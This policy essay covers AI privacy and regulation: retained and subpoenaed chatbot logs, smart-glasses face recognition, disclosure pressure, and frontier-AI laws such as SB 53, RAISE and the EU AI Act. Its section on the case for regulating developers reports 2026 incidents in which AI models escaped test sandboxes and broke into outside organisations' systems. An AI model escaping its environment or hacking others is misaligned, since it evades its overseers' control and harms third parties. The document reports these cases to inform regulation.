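More than a billion people a week use OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a talk by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology on the data AI companies may keep, which includes account details, prompts, whole conversations and inferences about the user. An assistant with access to email, workplace chat or a browser may also see private messages, browsing history, screenshots and login details. Someone who connects her inbox so that the assistant can find a plumber's invoice also gives it access to her sister's emails about a divorce, without her sister's consent.

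In January 2026 OpenAI added a health section to ChatGPT that can connect to medical records and fitness apps, and some heavy users also give their agents bank information. HIPAA, the 1996 federal medical privacy law, covers doctors, hospitals and insurers, but generally not consumer apps that patients send copies of their records to.

Wearable devices add sound and pictures. Meta and the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica make glasses that take photographs and video and answer spoken questions. EssilorLuxottica reported selling more than seven million pairs in 2025. ChatGPT has far more users, but each pair of glasses can record people who didn't buy one. Bee's wristband and Limitless's pendant can listen all day and turn the wearer's conversations into searchable text. Amazon bought Bee in 2025, and Meta bought Limitless that December. Both buyers have large advertising businesses.

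### Face recognition in glasses

Smart glasses would expose bystanders much more if they identified them to the wearer. In early June 2026 WIRED found code for this in the phone app that Meta's glasses use. Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, reports that Meta called the feature NameTag internally and had added core parts of it as early as January, but did not appear to have switched it on. Meta said it was only exploring the technology.

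Meta's smart glasses app was on 50 million phones. Meta removed facial recognition code from it a day after WIRED's report, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). Meta made the change quietly, according to *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Miller, 2026). It hadn't necessarily lost interest in the technology. *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) describes a patent published in August for a system that recognises the guests at a dinner party and edits a highlight reel of the evening, though companies patent many things they never sell.

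Owners can add face recognition themselves. In 2024 two Harvard students connected a pair of Meta's glasses to a public face search engine and to software that looked up names and addresses, then identified strangers on the Boston subway. This is close to the search that Zittrain imagined in 2008, and Meta did not have to approve it. Still, most owners will never build such a system, so what Meta ships will largely determine how many wearers can identify strangers. Face recognition also has good uses, such as OrCam's clip-on camera, which can tell a blind wearer which friend has come into the room. Limiting recognition to people who have agreed to be on the wearer's list would keep most of that benefit.

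Glasses that only record can also be a problem. Meta's glasses have a light on the frame meant to warn people that the camera is on, but Horne notes that some modders physically disable it.

### Advertisers and human reviewers

On 16 December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the advertisements they see, except in the EU, Britain and South Korea. People could opt out only by not using the assistant. Meta said it would leave out sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics. OpenAI started testing advertisements in some versions of ChatGPT in February 2026, matching them partly to the subject of the conversation. It said advertisers would not see the chats and that users could turn off personalisation.

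Keeping chats from advertisers protects users, but a click can still reveal what a user asked about. If an advertisement for knee braces appears only to people who have asked about knee pain, the seller learns that everyone who clicks has asked about it.

Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI had misled them about privacy because staff at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

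### Deleted chats and the New York Times case

OpenAI normally erases a deleted conversation within 30 days, but a court order prevented this for part of 2025. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted its records as evidence of how ChatGPT uses their articles. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation" of the logs and asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had deleted. By May OpenAI had not said that it would. On 13 May Wang ordered it to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang 2025).

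The order covered free accounts and most personal subscriptions. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, or business customers whose contracts stopped OpenAI from storing their data. So people using the free version lost privacy that the customers with the most bargaining power kept. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). In October, OpenAI still held some data from April to September.

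The publishers also asked to read 120 million of the chats, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. It then proposed instead to search those 20 million itself and hand over only the relevant ones, but Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein thought the privacy interest was weaker here because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, in the words quoted in Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*. OpenAI complied, and in March Wang ordered it to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

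OpenAI describes these demands as an attack on its users' privacy, but it also has an interest in keeping evidence from the people suing it. The publishers would struggle to show how often ChatGPT copies articles if they couldn't see what it wrote. Removing names and limiting who may read the logs reduced the privacy risk considerably. But a chat can still reveal who wrote it, for instance if someone pasted in a CV, and none of these users were parties to the case.

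Stein's reasoning resembles the third-party doctrine. *Chatrie* narrowed that doctrine six months later, but only for government searches, not for requests for evidence in private lawsuits.

### Police requests and searches by prompt

Police requests for chats are rising quickly. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the second half of 2024 lists 13 requests for content, meaning the text or files that users exchanged with its products. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 and disclosed data in response to 62. In the first half of 2026 it received 146, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, along with 620 requests for details such as names and payment records. Content requests rose about elevenfold in eighteen months, but still only to roughly one for every seven million weekly users. These counts exclude national security requests, which OpenAI may report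 only in broad ranges (0 to 249 in late 2025).

The first known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data became public in October 2025, though others may still be under seal (Pfefferkorn, 2025, *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*). Investigators wanted to identify the administrator of websites that hosted child sex abuse material. The suspect had shared some ChatGPT prompts with an undercover officer, and the government asked OpenAI whose account they came from. Abdalla considers the request appropriately narrow but warns that police could misuse the technique. A broader request might seek the identity of everyone who had asked a chatbot where to get abortion pills.

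The law on such requests is unsettled. Stanford Law School's internet research centre, CIS (2026), called the warrant's affidavit "kind of cagey" about how the federal law on stored communications classifies OpenAI. Best Lawyers suggests that *Chatrie* makes it harder for the government to apply the third-party doctrine to chats. That seems right, but judges have not yet decided how *Chatrie* applies to chatbots, and the government can still get the chats with a warrant.

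Prosecutors and opposing lawyers also obtain chats from the people who wrote them or from their devices. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that The Washington Post found at least 12 court cases in two years that used chatbot histories. Mondaq's *Can the Government Seize Your AI Prompts* describes two rulings from the same day. A New York judge held that a defendant's chats with Anthropic's Claude were not privileged, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy, which few users read, lets it disclose data to the government. A Michigan judge protected the ChatGPT prompts of a plaintiff without a lawyer.

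### Friends' addresses and a free pizza

People who connect an inbox to an assistant also make that choice for everyone who has written to them. A well-known experiment suggests that they may give this little thought. In 2014 a student club offered every MIT undergraduate $100 in Bitcoin, and 3,108 signed up for a digital wallet. Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, used the sign-up to study how the students treated their friends' contact details. The form asked each student for five friends' email addresses. Half the students also saw a second question, which promised a free pizza if they named three friends to share it with.

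Among students who saw both questions, 5% gave only invalid addresses the first time, and 2.5% did so when offered a pizza. Students who had said they cared a lot about privacy responded to the pizza much as the others did.

The experiment shows fairly well that most people will pass on a friend's details when the request seems ordinary. About 95% of the students had already given at least one real address without being offered anything, and the pizza made a net difference of only about 40 students out of 1,543. The disclosure was also a mild one, because the addresses were in MIT's online directory and naming a friend to share a pizza with is arguably a favour to the friend. Connecting an inbox to an AI assistant seems ordinary too, but it reveals far more than an address, and the friends aren't asked, just as a DNA customer's relatives aren't.

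In another part of the experiment, which may matter more for AI products, half the students saw a reassuring text about encryption software that had no bearing on the privacy of their Bitcoin transactions. Those students then took fewer steps to avoid surveillance than the others did. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) concludes that more information about privacy does not make people's choices match their stated preferences. A company's promise to keep chats private from advertisers could likewise make users careless about other risks, even if the company keeps it.

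### An assistant as a character witness

AI Frontiers' *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching* (2026) predicts that people will use these records to vouch for themselves. An assistant that had read someone's messages and calendar for years could tell an employer that she is reliable, or a landlord that she is honest about money. At first, a few people might use such references to back up claims about past contracting projects or to show that their dating profiles are accurate. Later, not having one would look suspicious. A reference based on more data would be more credible, so people would face pressure to give the assistant nearly everything.

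The essay's examples only partly support this. More than 21 million American drivers let insurers track their driving in return for discounts of up to 40%. But that is fewer than one in ten of the country's roughly 240 million licensed drivers, although insurers have offered tracking for many years. Zhima Credit, which the Chinese company Ant Group launched in 2015, gives people a score that can help them get a loan or join a dating site. It claims more than 700 million authenticated users, but many of them may never have shown anyone their score. The essay also cites the American FICO credit score, which is hardly opt-in, because lenders report on borrowers whether or not they want a score.

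Some disclosure is also useful. The economists Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that drivers in one American insurer's programme became about 30% safer while the insurer monitored them. A tenant new to the country, with no credit history, might be glad of a reference from her AI assistant.

### Why silence starts to look bad

The essay relies on an effect called *unraveling*, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom described in separate papers in 1981. The people with the best records disclose them first. Those who stay silent then look worse on average, which gives the people with the next-best records a reason to disclose.

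Suppose assistants score tenants from 0 to 100, the scores are spread evenly, and nobody can fake one. Landlords value a tenant who discloses her score at that score, and value every silent tenant at the silent group's average. The effort of disclosing and the discomfort of exposure are together as bad for a tenant as losing 20 points.

1. At first nobody discloses, so every tenant counts as 50. Disclosing pays for anyone whose score minus 20 is above 50, so tenants above 70 disclose.
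2. The silent tenants now range from 0 to 70 and average 35. Disclosing pays for anyone above 55.
3. The silent average drops to 27.5, and disclosing pays for anyone above 47.5.
4. The cutoff keeps falling until it reaches 40. The silent average is then 20, and a tenant with a score of 40 gets 20 points whether she discloses or not.

In general, if disclosing costs *c* and the cutoff is *t*, the tenant at the cutoff gets *t* − *c* by disclosing and *t*/2 by staying silent. These are equal when *t* = 2*c*, so everyone above 2*c* discloses. Lowering the cost from 20 to 5 therefore raises the share of tenants who disclose from 60% to 90%. AI Frontiers argues that AI will lower this cost, because an assistant that already has the data could write a credible reference at the touch of a button.

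Some of the 60% or 90% of tenants who disclose would prefer that nobody could. If nobody could disclose, every tenant would count as 50. With a cost of 20, only tenants above 70 do better than that by disclosing. Those between 40 and 70 end up worse off than before, but they are under pressure to disclose because staying silent would now leave them even worse off. They make up exactly half of those who disclose in this example, and the share who lose out this way is the same at any cost below 50.

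The model also assumes that people stay silent only because their scores are low. Suppose 30% of tenants refuse on principle, whatever their score, and landlords know it. With a cost of 5, the share who disclose falls from 90% to about 42%. The refusers account for 27 points of that drop, and the other 21 come from tenants who can now stay silent without looking so bad. A large group that refuses character references would therefore protect many others, whereas a person who refuses a DNA test does almost nothing to protect her relatives.

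People also seem less suspicious of withheld information than the theory assumes. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people who received no information did not lower their estimate of the sender as much as they should have. This may help explain why so few drivers accept tracking.

### Laws that bind whoever receives the data

AI Frontiers argues that privacy legislation "cannot stop individuals from opting in to disclosure themselves". This is largely true of laws that rely on consent, but a law can also forbid the recipient to ask for the information or use it. If a landlord can't use a tenant's score, the tenant gains nothing by disclosing it, and in the model nobody would disclose it if doing so had even a small downside.

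The United States did this for lie detectors with the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which bars most private employers from asking workers or applicants to take a test and from using or even accepting the results. Workers generally can't waive this protection, so an applicant who volunteers a good result gains no lawful advantage, and other applicants have no reason to do the same. The Act seems to have worked well against its main target, routine screening. Estimates from the 1980s put private employers' tests at about two million a year, most of them for such screening. But Congress exempted government employers and some security and drug companies, and many other employers turned to written honesty questionnaires.

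A character reference from an assistant might already fall under the Act in some cases. The Act covers any device similar to a polygraph whose results people use to give an opinion on someone's honesty. It is unclear whether a language model counts, but in 2024 a federal judge allowed a job applicant to sue the pharmacy chain CVS over AI-scored video interviews under Massachusetts's lie detector law.

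The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars employers from requesting, buying or using genetic information, including a family's medical history, with a few exceptions. It also restricts health insurers but not life insurers, which can still ask for this information in most states. The federal regulator receives only a few hundred complaints a year under the Act, which could mean that employers obey it or that workers rarely find out about violations. In the first case to reach a jury verdict, in 2015, a Georgia warehouse company had tested two workers' DNA to find out who was leaving faeces in the building. The tests cleared both men, and the jury awarded them more than $2 million, though a legal cap reduced the award.

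Withholding information from employers can also backfire. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications in New Jersey and New York City before and after laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Among employers that had previously asked, white applicants went from getting 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants to getting 43% more. Employers had apparently started using race to guess who had a record. A ban on AI references could lead landlords to judge tenants by race in the same way, unless someone also enforced the laws against discrimination.

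The EU's AI Act already has a rule that could apply to AI references. Since February 2025 it has banned AI social scoring that leads to unfavourable treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, even if the person consents. A landlord who rejected an applicant because of a score built from the applicant's private chats might well violate this ban.

Such rules are easiest to enforce against large employers and insurers, which have written procedures and keep records. A landlord with two flats can glance at a reference on an applicant's phone and deny that it affected the decision. The law can do even less about a person who won't go on a date without seeing a reference, but it could forbid dating apps from marking the profiles of people who haven't provided one.

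## AI laws aimed at a few frontier developers

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models. California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that places special duties on these companies. These laws are AI's closest equivalent to the Privacy Act of 1974. The Privacy Act could name federal agencies, but no official list of frontier developers exists, so lawmakers have had to identify them by numerical thresholds.

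### Counting operations and revenue

All three laws measure a model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. An Nvidia H100 chip performs up to about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, reaching 10^26 would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour, which few organisations can spend on one model.

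SB 53 requires every company above this line to publish a short report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bars them from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers. "Large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. About every three months, they must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally. The clause on fines covers only large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law but not face a fine under that clause.

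The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's thresholds and most of its duties. It also creates an office to oversee the large developers and requires them to fund that office. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 27 March 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026).

Both states weakened their bills. New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California legislators dropped independent audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that California can fine.

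The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. One criterion is the number of users, which is unusual among central-actor rules.

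| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25, or by designation |
| Annual revenue for the full duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | No threshold |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
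| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |

### Fifty people in a single incident

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. New York uses the same definition. Both states exclude lawful activity by the federal government, the actor the Privacy Act was written to restrain.

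SB 53's "single incident" requirement excludes most harm that builds up across many users. Roughly 1.2 million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that show signs of suicidal planning. If ChatGPT slightly raised their risk of suicide, each extra death would be a separate incident, so SB 53 would not cover the harm even though it covers the company.

Many makers of companions and agents fall below the computing threshold altogether. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Llama-3.1-70B, the model behind Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbot, has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

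6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24

This is a sixteenth of the American threshold and below the European one, yet people became attached to the chatbot within a month. OpenClaw's contributors don't train a model. These laws have even less to do with data collection, since a company that stores or sells people's chats can do a good deal of harm without its model doing anything dangerous.

Other parts of the EU Act cover some of this. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploits people's age or disability, in ways that distort their behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban applies to small companion apps as well as to OpenAI, and fines can reach 7% of turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the systemic-risk rules. But a chatbot that manipulates someone into staying another minute when they say goodbye probably doesn't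 cause "significant harm", and regulators may struggle to prove that thousands of such minutes add up to it.

The Act also requires chatbots to tell users that they are AI, and it bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Its frontier rules also go further than California's. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, 2026) reports that providers of systemic-risk models must address harmful manipulation and threats to basic rights as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

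### Why begin with the developers

The case for these laws starts with how bad the worst outcomes could be. An engineered virus can't be recalled once it is released, whereas a town can cancel its licence plate readers if they do more harm than good. People usually learn to regulate a product by seeing what goes wrong with it, which is a dangerous way to learn when the first failure could kill thousands.

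Developers are also the easiest place to intervene. Having experts test whether one model gives useful help with a biological weapon is far easier for a regulator than watching everyone who might ask for that help. If the developer fixes the problem before release, the fix reaches every user of its service, including those who would never have read a warning. By contrast, the tens of thousands of people who exposed their OpenClaw agents to the internet had to be persuaded individually to secure them.

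Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened this argument. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and breached the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and entered the systems of three other organisations. Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, a rate that matters only to somebody running tests on this scale. No user had chosen any of this, so the harm came from a central actor's own conduct.

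The episode is also a reason to require developers to keep and review records. The victims might have noticed a break-in, but only Anthropic could search all of its test transcripts for similar ones.

American officials responded mainly with an older law. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands of more than 50 pages each for information about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The previous week, a new White House task force had announced that AI companies must immediately report and remedy incidents.

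SB 53 might not have required a report of the breaches. It defines a critical safety incident as a loss of control that injures or kills someone, a theft of the model that injures someone, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model deceiving its own developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. An AI that breaks into a few companies without hurting anyone could fall outside this definition, unless its escape counts as deception. The definition seems too narrow for inspectors, who would want to hear about near misses like this.

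The EU has moved further towards enforcement. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to its AI Office, which can interview companies' staff. In August, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the Act (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). According to PYMNTS (2026), OpenAI later filed a report on another incident, in which a group of its agents had taken control of a German website.

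*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January. The Commission has said only that it is assessing their replies to its October questions. One obstacle is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the summer breaches happened during tests. The Commission could argue that poor risk assessment in the laboratory is itself a violation, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). California's law explicitly covers internal use, though its fines are much smaller.

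### Harm with no last step to blame

In a 2019 essay for Lawfare, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that discussions of AI danger concentrate on misuse and accidents, which both direct attention to the last step before the harm. They wanted people also to consider *structural risk*, meaning the ways a technology changes the situation in which everyone makes decisions. One of their examples was the railways of 1914. Historians have argued that Europe's tight mobilisation timetables pushed governments towards war. This risk didn't depend on trains being faulty or misused, so safety tests on locomotives would not have revealed it.

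Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* similarly distinguishes catastrophes by how quickly they develop. A "decisive" catastrophe comes suddenly, for instance when a very capable system escapes control. In an "accumulative" one, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and lost trust weaken institutions until a shock they would once have survived brings them down. SB 53 is written for the decisive kind. Kasirzadeh's argument for the accumulative kind rests on a scenario, which shows that such a path is coherent but not how likely it is.

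Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A state that relies on its citizens' taxes and labour has reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI does most of the work, this reason weakens. This can happen through individually sensible choices, as when a firm automates because its competitors have, or a minister takes an AI's advice because it is usually better. In this scenario, people and institutions throughout society adopt AI separately, with pressure to do so at every step.

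The argument is serious, but law and habit may matter more than it implies. Pensioners supply little labour, yet few governments are willing to ignore them. Supporters of the argument can answer that pensioners vote in a system that still depends on everyone else's work. The extent of the danger depends on how completely AI replaces human work, which no test of a single model could measure.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise a more technical problem with watching models. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and Dafoe is one of the group. They call an improvement a *non-model gain* if it doesn't come from a better base model, and describe three kinds:

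- *Inference gain* comes from letting a model use more computing power while it answers.
- *Systems gain* comes from the tools and software built around a model. Google's Big Sleep, for example, found a previously unknown security flaw by giving a language model a code browser and a debugger.
- *Asset gain* comes from restricted resources that the developer doesn't have, such as classified data.

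Developers test a model before release, but outsiders keep finding better ways to use it afterwards. The laws' thresholds count the compute used in training and leave out these later gains.

Goemans and colleagues also describe *diffusion effects*, which arise when many AI systems are in use and interact. If most people rely on one model, a subtle flaw in it affects them all, as when 50 agents on the same GPT model crowded onto the same road. Agents in connected markets could also trigger failures in one another. Google would benefit if regulators spent less time on developers, but the group wants these broader measures added to model testing, which it expects to remain important.

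Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of controlling models at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that restricting powerful AI to a few actors is hard to enforce, concentrates power, and fails badly once one model leaks. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences in the many places an attack would hit. When a model is asked to write a persuasive email, the request often doesn't show whether the email will carry an honest offer or a link to a fake bank. An email filter can check the link, whether a person or a model wrote the message.

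Resilience works well against phishing and floods of AI-written claims, and it also works against open models that no developer can recall. It is less reassuring against pandemics, because the virus would spread during the months it takes to make a new vaccine. Testing a handful of models for that danger seems worth the trouble even if it delays an attacker by only a year.

### What 272 experts worried about

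In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers in between so that they can reconsider. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran one in late 2025 with 272 AI experts from 37 countries. The experts estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how severe the harm would be over five years from the risks they knew about.

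Three risks tied for first place at 3.49: AI with dangerous capabilities, reckless competition between developers or states, and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power (3.47) and false information (3.44) scored so close to these that the order means little. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks if governments and companies added no new safeguards. A catastrophe meant either more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion, so these figures are not estimates of mass death alone.

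The panel rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable to AI risks. It rated the developers of general-purpose AI, together with governments and standards bodies, as the most responsible for addressing those risks. One expert drew a comparison with misinformation on social media, which individuals share but for which platforms are "the best point of intervention".

The ranking doesn't support a list of harms as short as California's. Of the top five risks, SB 53 deals directly with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. It does nothing about concentrated power, and it can affect competition only slightly, by making companies publish their safety practices. The experts gave environmental harm a 12% chance of becoming catastrophic even with sensible safeguards, and inequality and unemployment an 11% chance. Those odds are about the same as for weapons, and both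 harms would come largely from wide use of AI.

Overreliance on AI, the risk closest to the worries about companions, came 20th of 24 for severity. But it came eighth when experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may leave out something people care about, or that experts judge risks outside their own field by how familiar they are. The scale may also favour sudden harms, because a cyberattack is easier to picture as a catastrophe than a slow social change.

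The estimates are opinions from people who study AI risk, who may be more worried than most. Only 20% of the 826 directly invited experts took part. The study also didn't cover which safeguards would work, so it can't show whether a regulator's time would do more good at a frontier developer or elsewhere.

### How long the chokepoint will last

These laws work only while dangerous models require an enormous training run. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take an eighth as many two years later, or 1.25 × 10^25. SB 53 would have covered the company that trained the first model but not the one that matched it.

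Models can also perform better by using more computation when they answer, which narrows the gap further. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model that beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The original training run for its base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold, though later training added to this. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. The state must review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the review only produces recommendations. Legislators removed a proposed power for the attorney general to adjust the definitions.

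A company that publishes a model's weights must still meet its duties under SB 53 when it releases them. Someone who later downloads the model and removes its safeguards probably hasn't used enough computing power to count as a frontier developer.

Decentralised training, in which volunteers or small firms pool computers over the internet, would be even harder to regulate. So far it has been done on a much smaller scale. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model of 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. By the same rule of thumb, that took 6 × 10^22 operations, about 1/1,700 of the American threshold. Later projects have been larger. New York's law partly provides for such projects, because it defines a person to include a group "acting in concert". But a group without $500 million in revenue would escape the fines.

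The chokepoint is therefore better understood as temporary. The newest capabilities still tend to appear first at a few rich companies, so oversight there can give everyone else some months to prepare before cheaper models catch up. Those months are much more valuable if somebody uses them to fix vulnerable software and prepare hospitals, which Narayanan and Kapoor would put first.

### Does one fear crowd out the other?

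People who worry about AI's present harms often complain that talk of catastrophe distracts from those harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about AI's existential risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion, but attention could still be scarcer for lawmakers, who have a fixed number of days in a session.

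The legislative record so far gives little support to the complaint. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and its companion law, SB 243, two weeks later. The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic covered privacy policies as well as security incidents. The FTC sent them on the day eight states sued OpenAI over harm to its users.

Europe offers the best evidence for the opposing view, that frontier AI drew attention away from other uses. The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on schedule in August 2026, while the EU delayed its rules for high-risk uses. But the Commission had proposed the delay after companies complained about the burden and the technical standards ran late, so fear of catastrophe explains it poorly. Business opposition also helped narrow the Privacy Act in 1974.

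## Policy tools for one actor and for many users

A warrant requirement can restrain a police department because a judge knows who the police are, reads their application and can throw out evidence they obtained unlawfully. No judge can oversee millions of people with doorbell cameras this way. Governments have other tools for widely used products, but each works only under certain conditions. Pollution and music file sharing are older problems with many small contributors, and they provide some evidence about which tools work.

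### What a supervisor needs

Besides warrants, the classic tools against one powerful body are audits, licences and bans on holding certain data. They all need a known target, few enough decisions for someone to review, and a penalty severe enough to deter. A ban is the simplest to state. The Privacy Act, for example, generally forbids agencies to record how people use their First Amendment rights, though someone still has to audit the files to check that agencies comply. A licence has a built-in penalty because the authority that granted it can revoke it.

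These tools fail fastest when there is too much to review. Google received more than 11,000 geofence warrants in 2020. At an hour each, about six full-time magistrates could review them all. Flock's cameras collect more than 20 billion plate scans a month, and checking each one for a second would take about 37,000 people working full time. Courts can't supervise collection on that scale, but they can supervise searches of the data, which are far fewer. A warrant rule therefore still makes sense for data that millions of people supplied.

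### Changing the product, the company or the recipient

A design rule works only if the manufacturer can change the product and owners have little reason to change it back. A doorbell sold with its microphone off meets both conditions, since most owners mainly want to see who is at the door. Ben-Shahar (2018), in *Data Pollution*, doubts that defaults achieve much when a company profits from its users' data, because users can undo the default with one click and the company will encourage them to. But the result seems to depend on who writes the prompt that asks users to choose. In 2021 Apple made iPhone apps ask permission, through a prompt that Apple designed, before tracking people across other companies' apps, and most people refused. Where the seller writes the prompt and profits when users agree, lawmakers may have to make the protective setting mandatory. Google did not need such a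 prompt to move location records onto users' phones.

Liability works only if a victim can identify a company that is able to pay and prove that it caused the harm. Often the victim can't prove this. Suppose a thief uses a woman's identity after four companies have each lost her data. If all four are equally likely to be the source, there is a 25% chance that any particular one was responsible. A civil court normally requires more than 50%, so none of them pays. Ben-Shahar considers charging companies for the risk they create instead. He cites a Justice Department estimate that identity theft costs a victim $1,500 on average. If a breach exposed a million people and raised each one's chance of becoming a victim by two percentage points, the expected loss would be $30 million. American courts have mostly rejected such claims from individuals, so he looks to public agencies to impose the charge.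 He would also require companies to carry insurance, which would help when a firm like 23andMe can't pay for the damage.

Limits on recipients, such as the ban on most workplace lie detector tests, work only if the recipient keeps records and fears a penalty. They are the only tool here that directly removes the reward for giving in to pressure to join.

### Duties, charges and education for users

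A duty on users needs some way to detect violations. Kuh (2012) describes how American regulators look for illegal building in aerial images, and how chips in rubbish bins can show whether a household recycles. In *When Government Intrudes* (2012), she argues that such enforcement meets serious privacy objections mainly when the behaviour takes place in the home, and that governments already regulate much other individual behaviour without much complaint. By that test, a duty could reasonably cover a doorbell camera pointed at the street, which a neighbour can see and complain about, but it would be poorly suited to an AI agent on a home computer. In *Environmental Privacy*, Kuh (2015) accepts that policies on individual behaviour need information about individuals, and thinks the environmental benefit can justify collecting it. That justification is harder to accept when the duty is meant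 to protect privacy. Age checks and agent identifiers raise the same difficulty.

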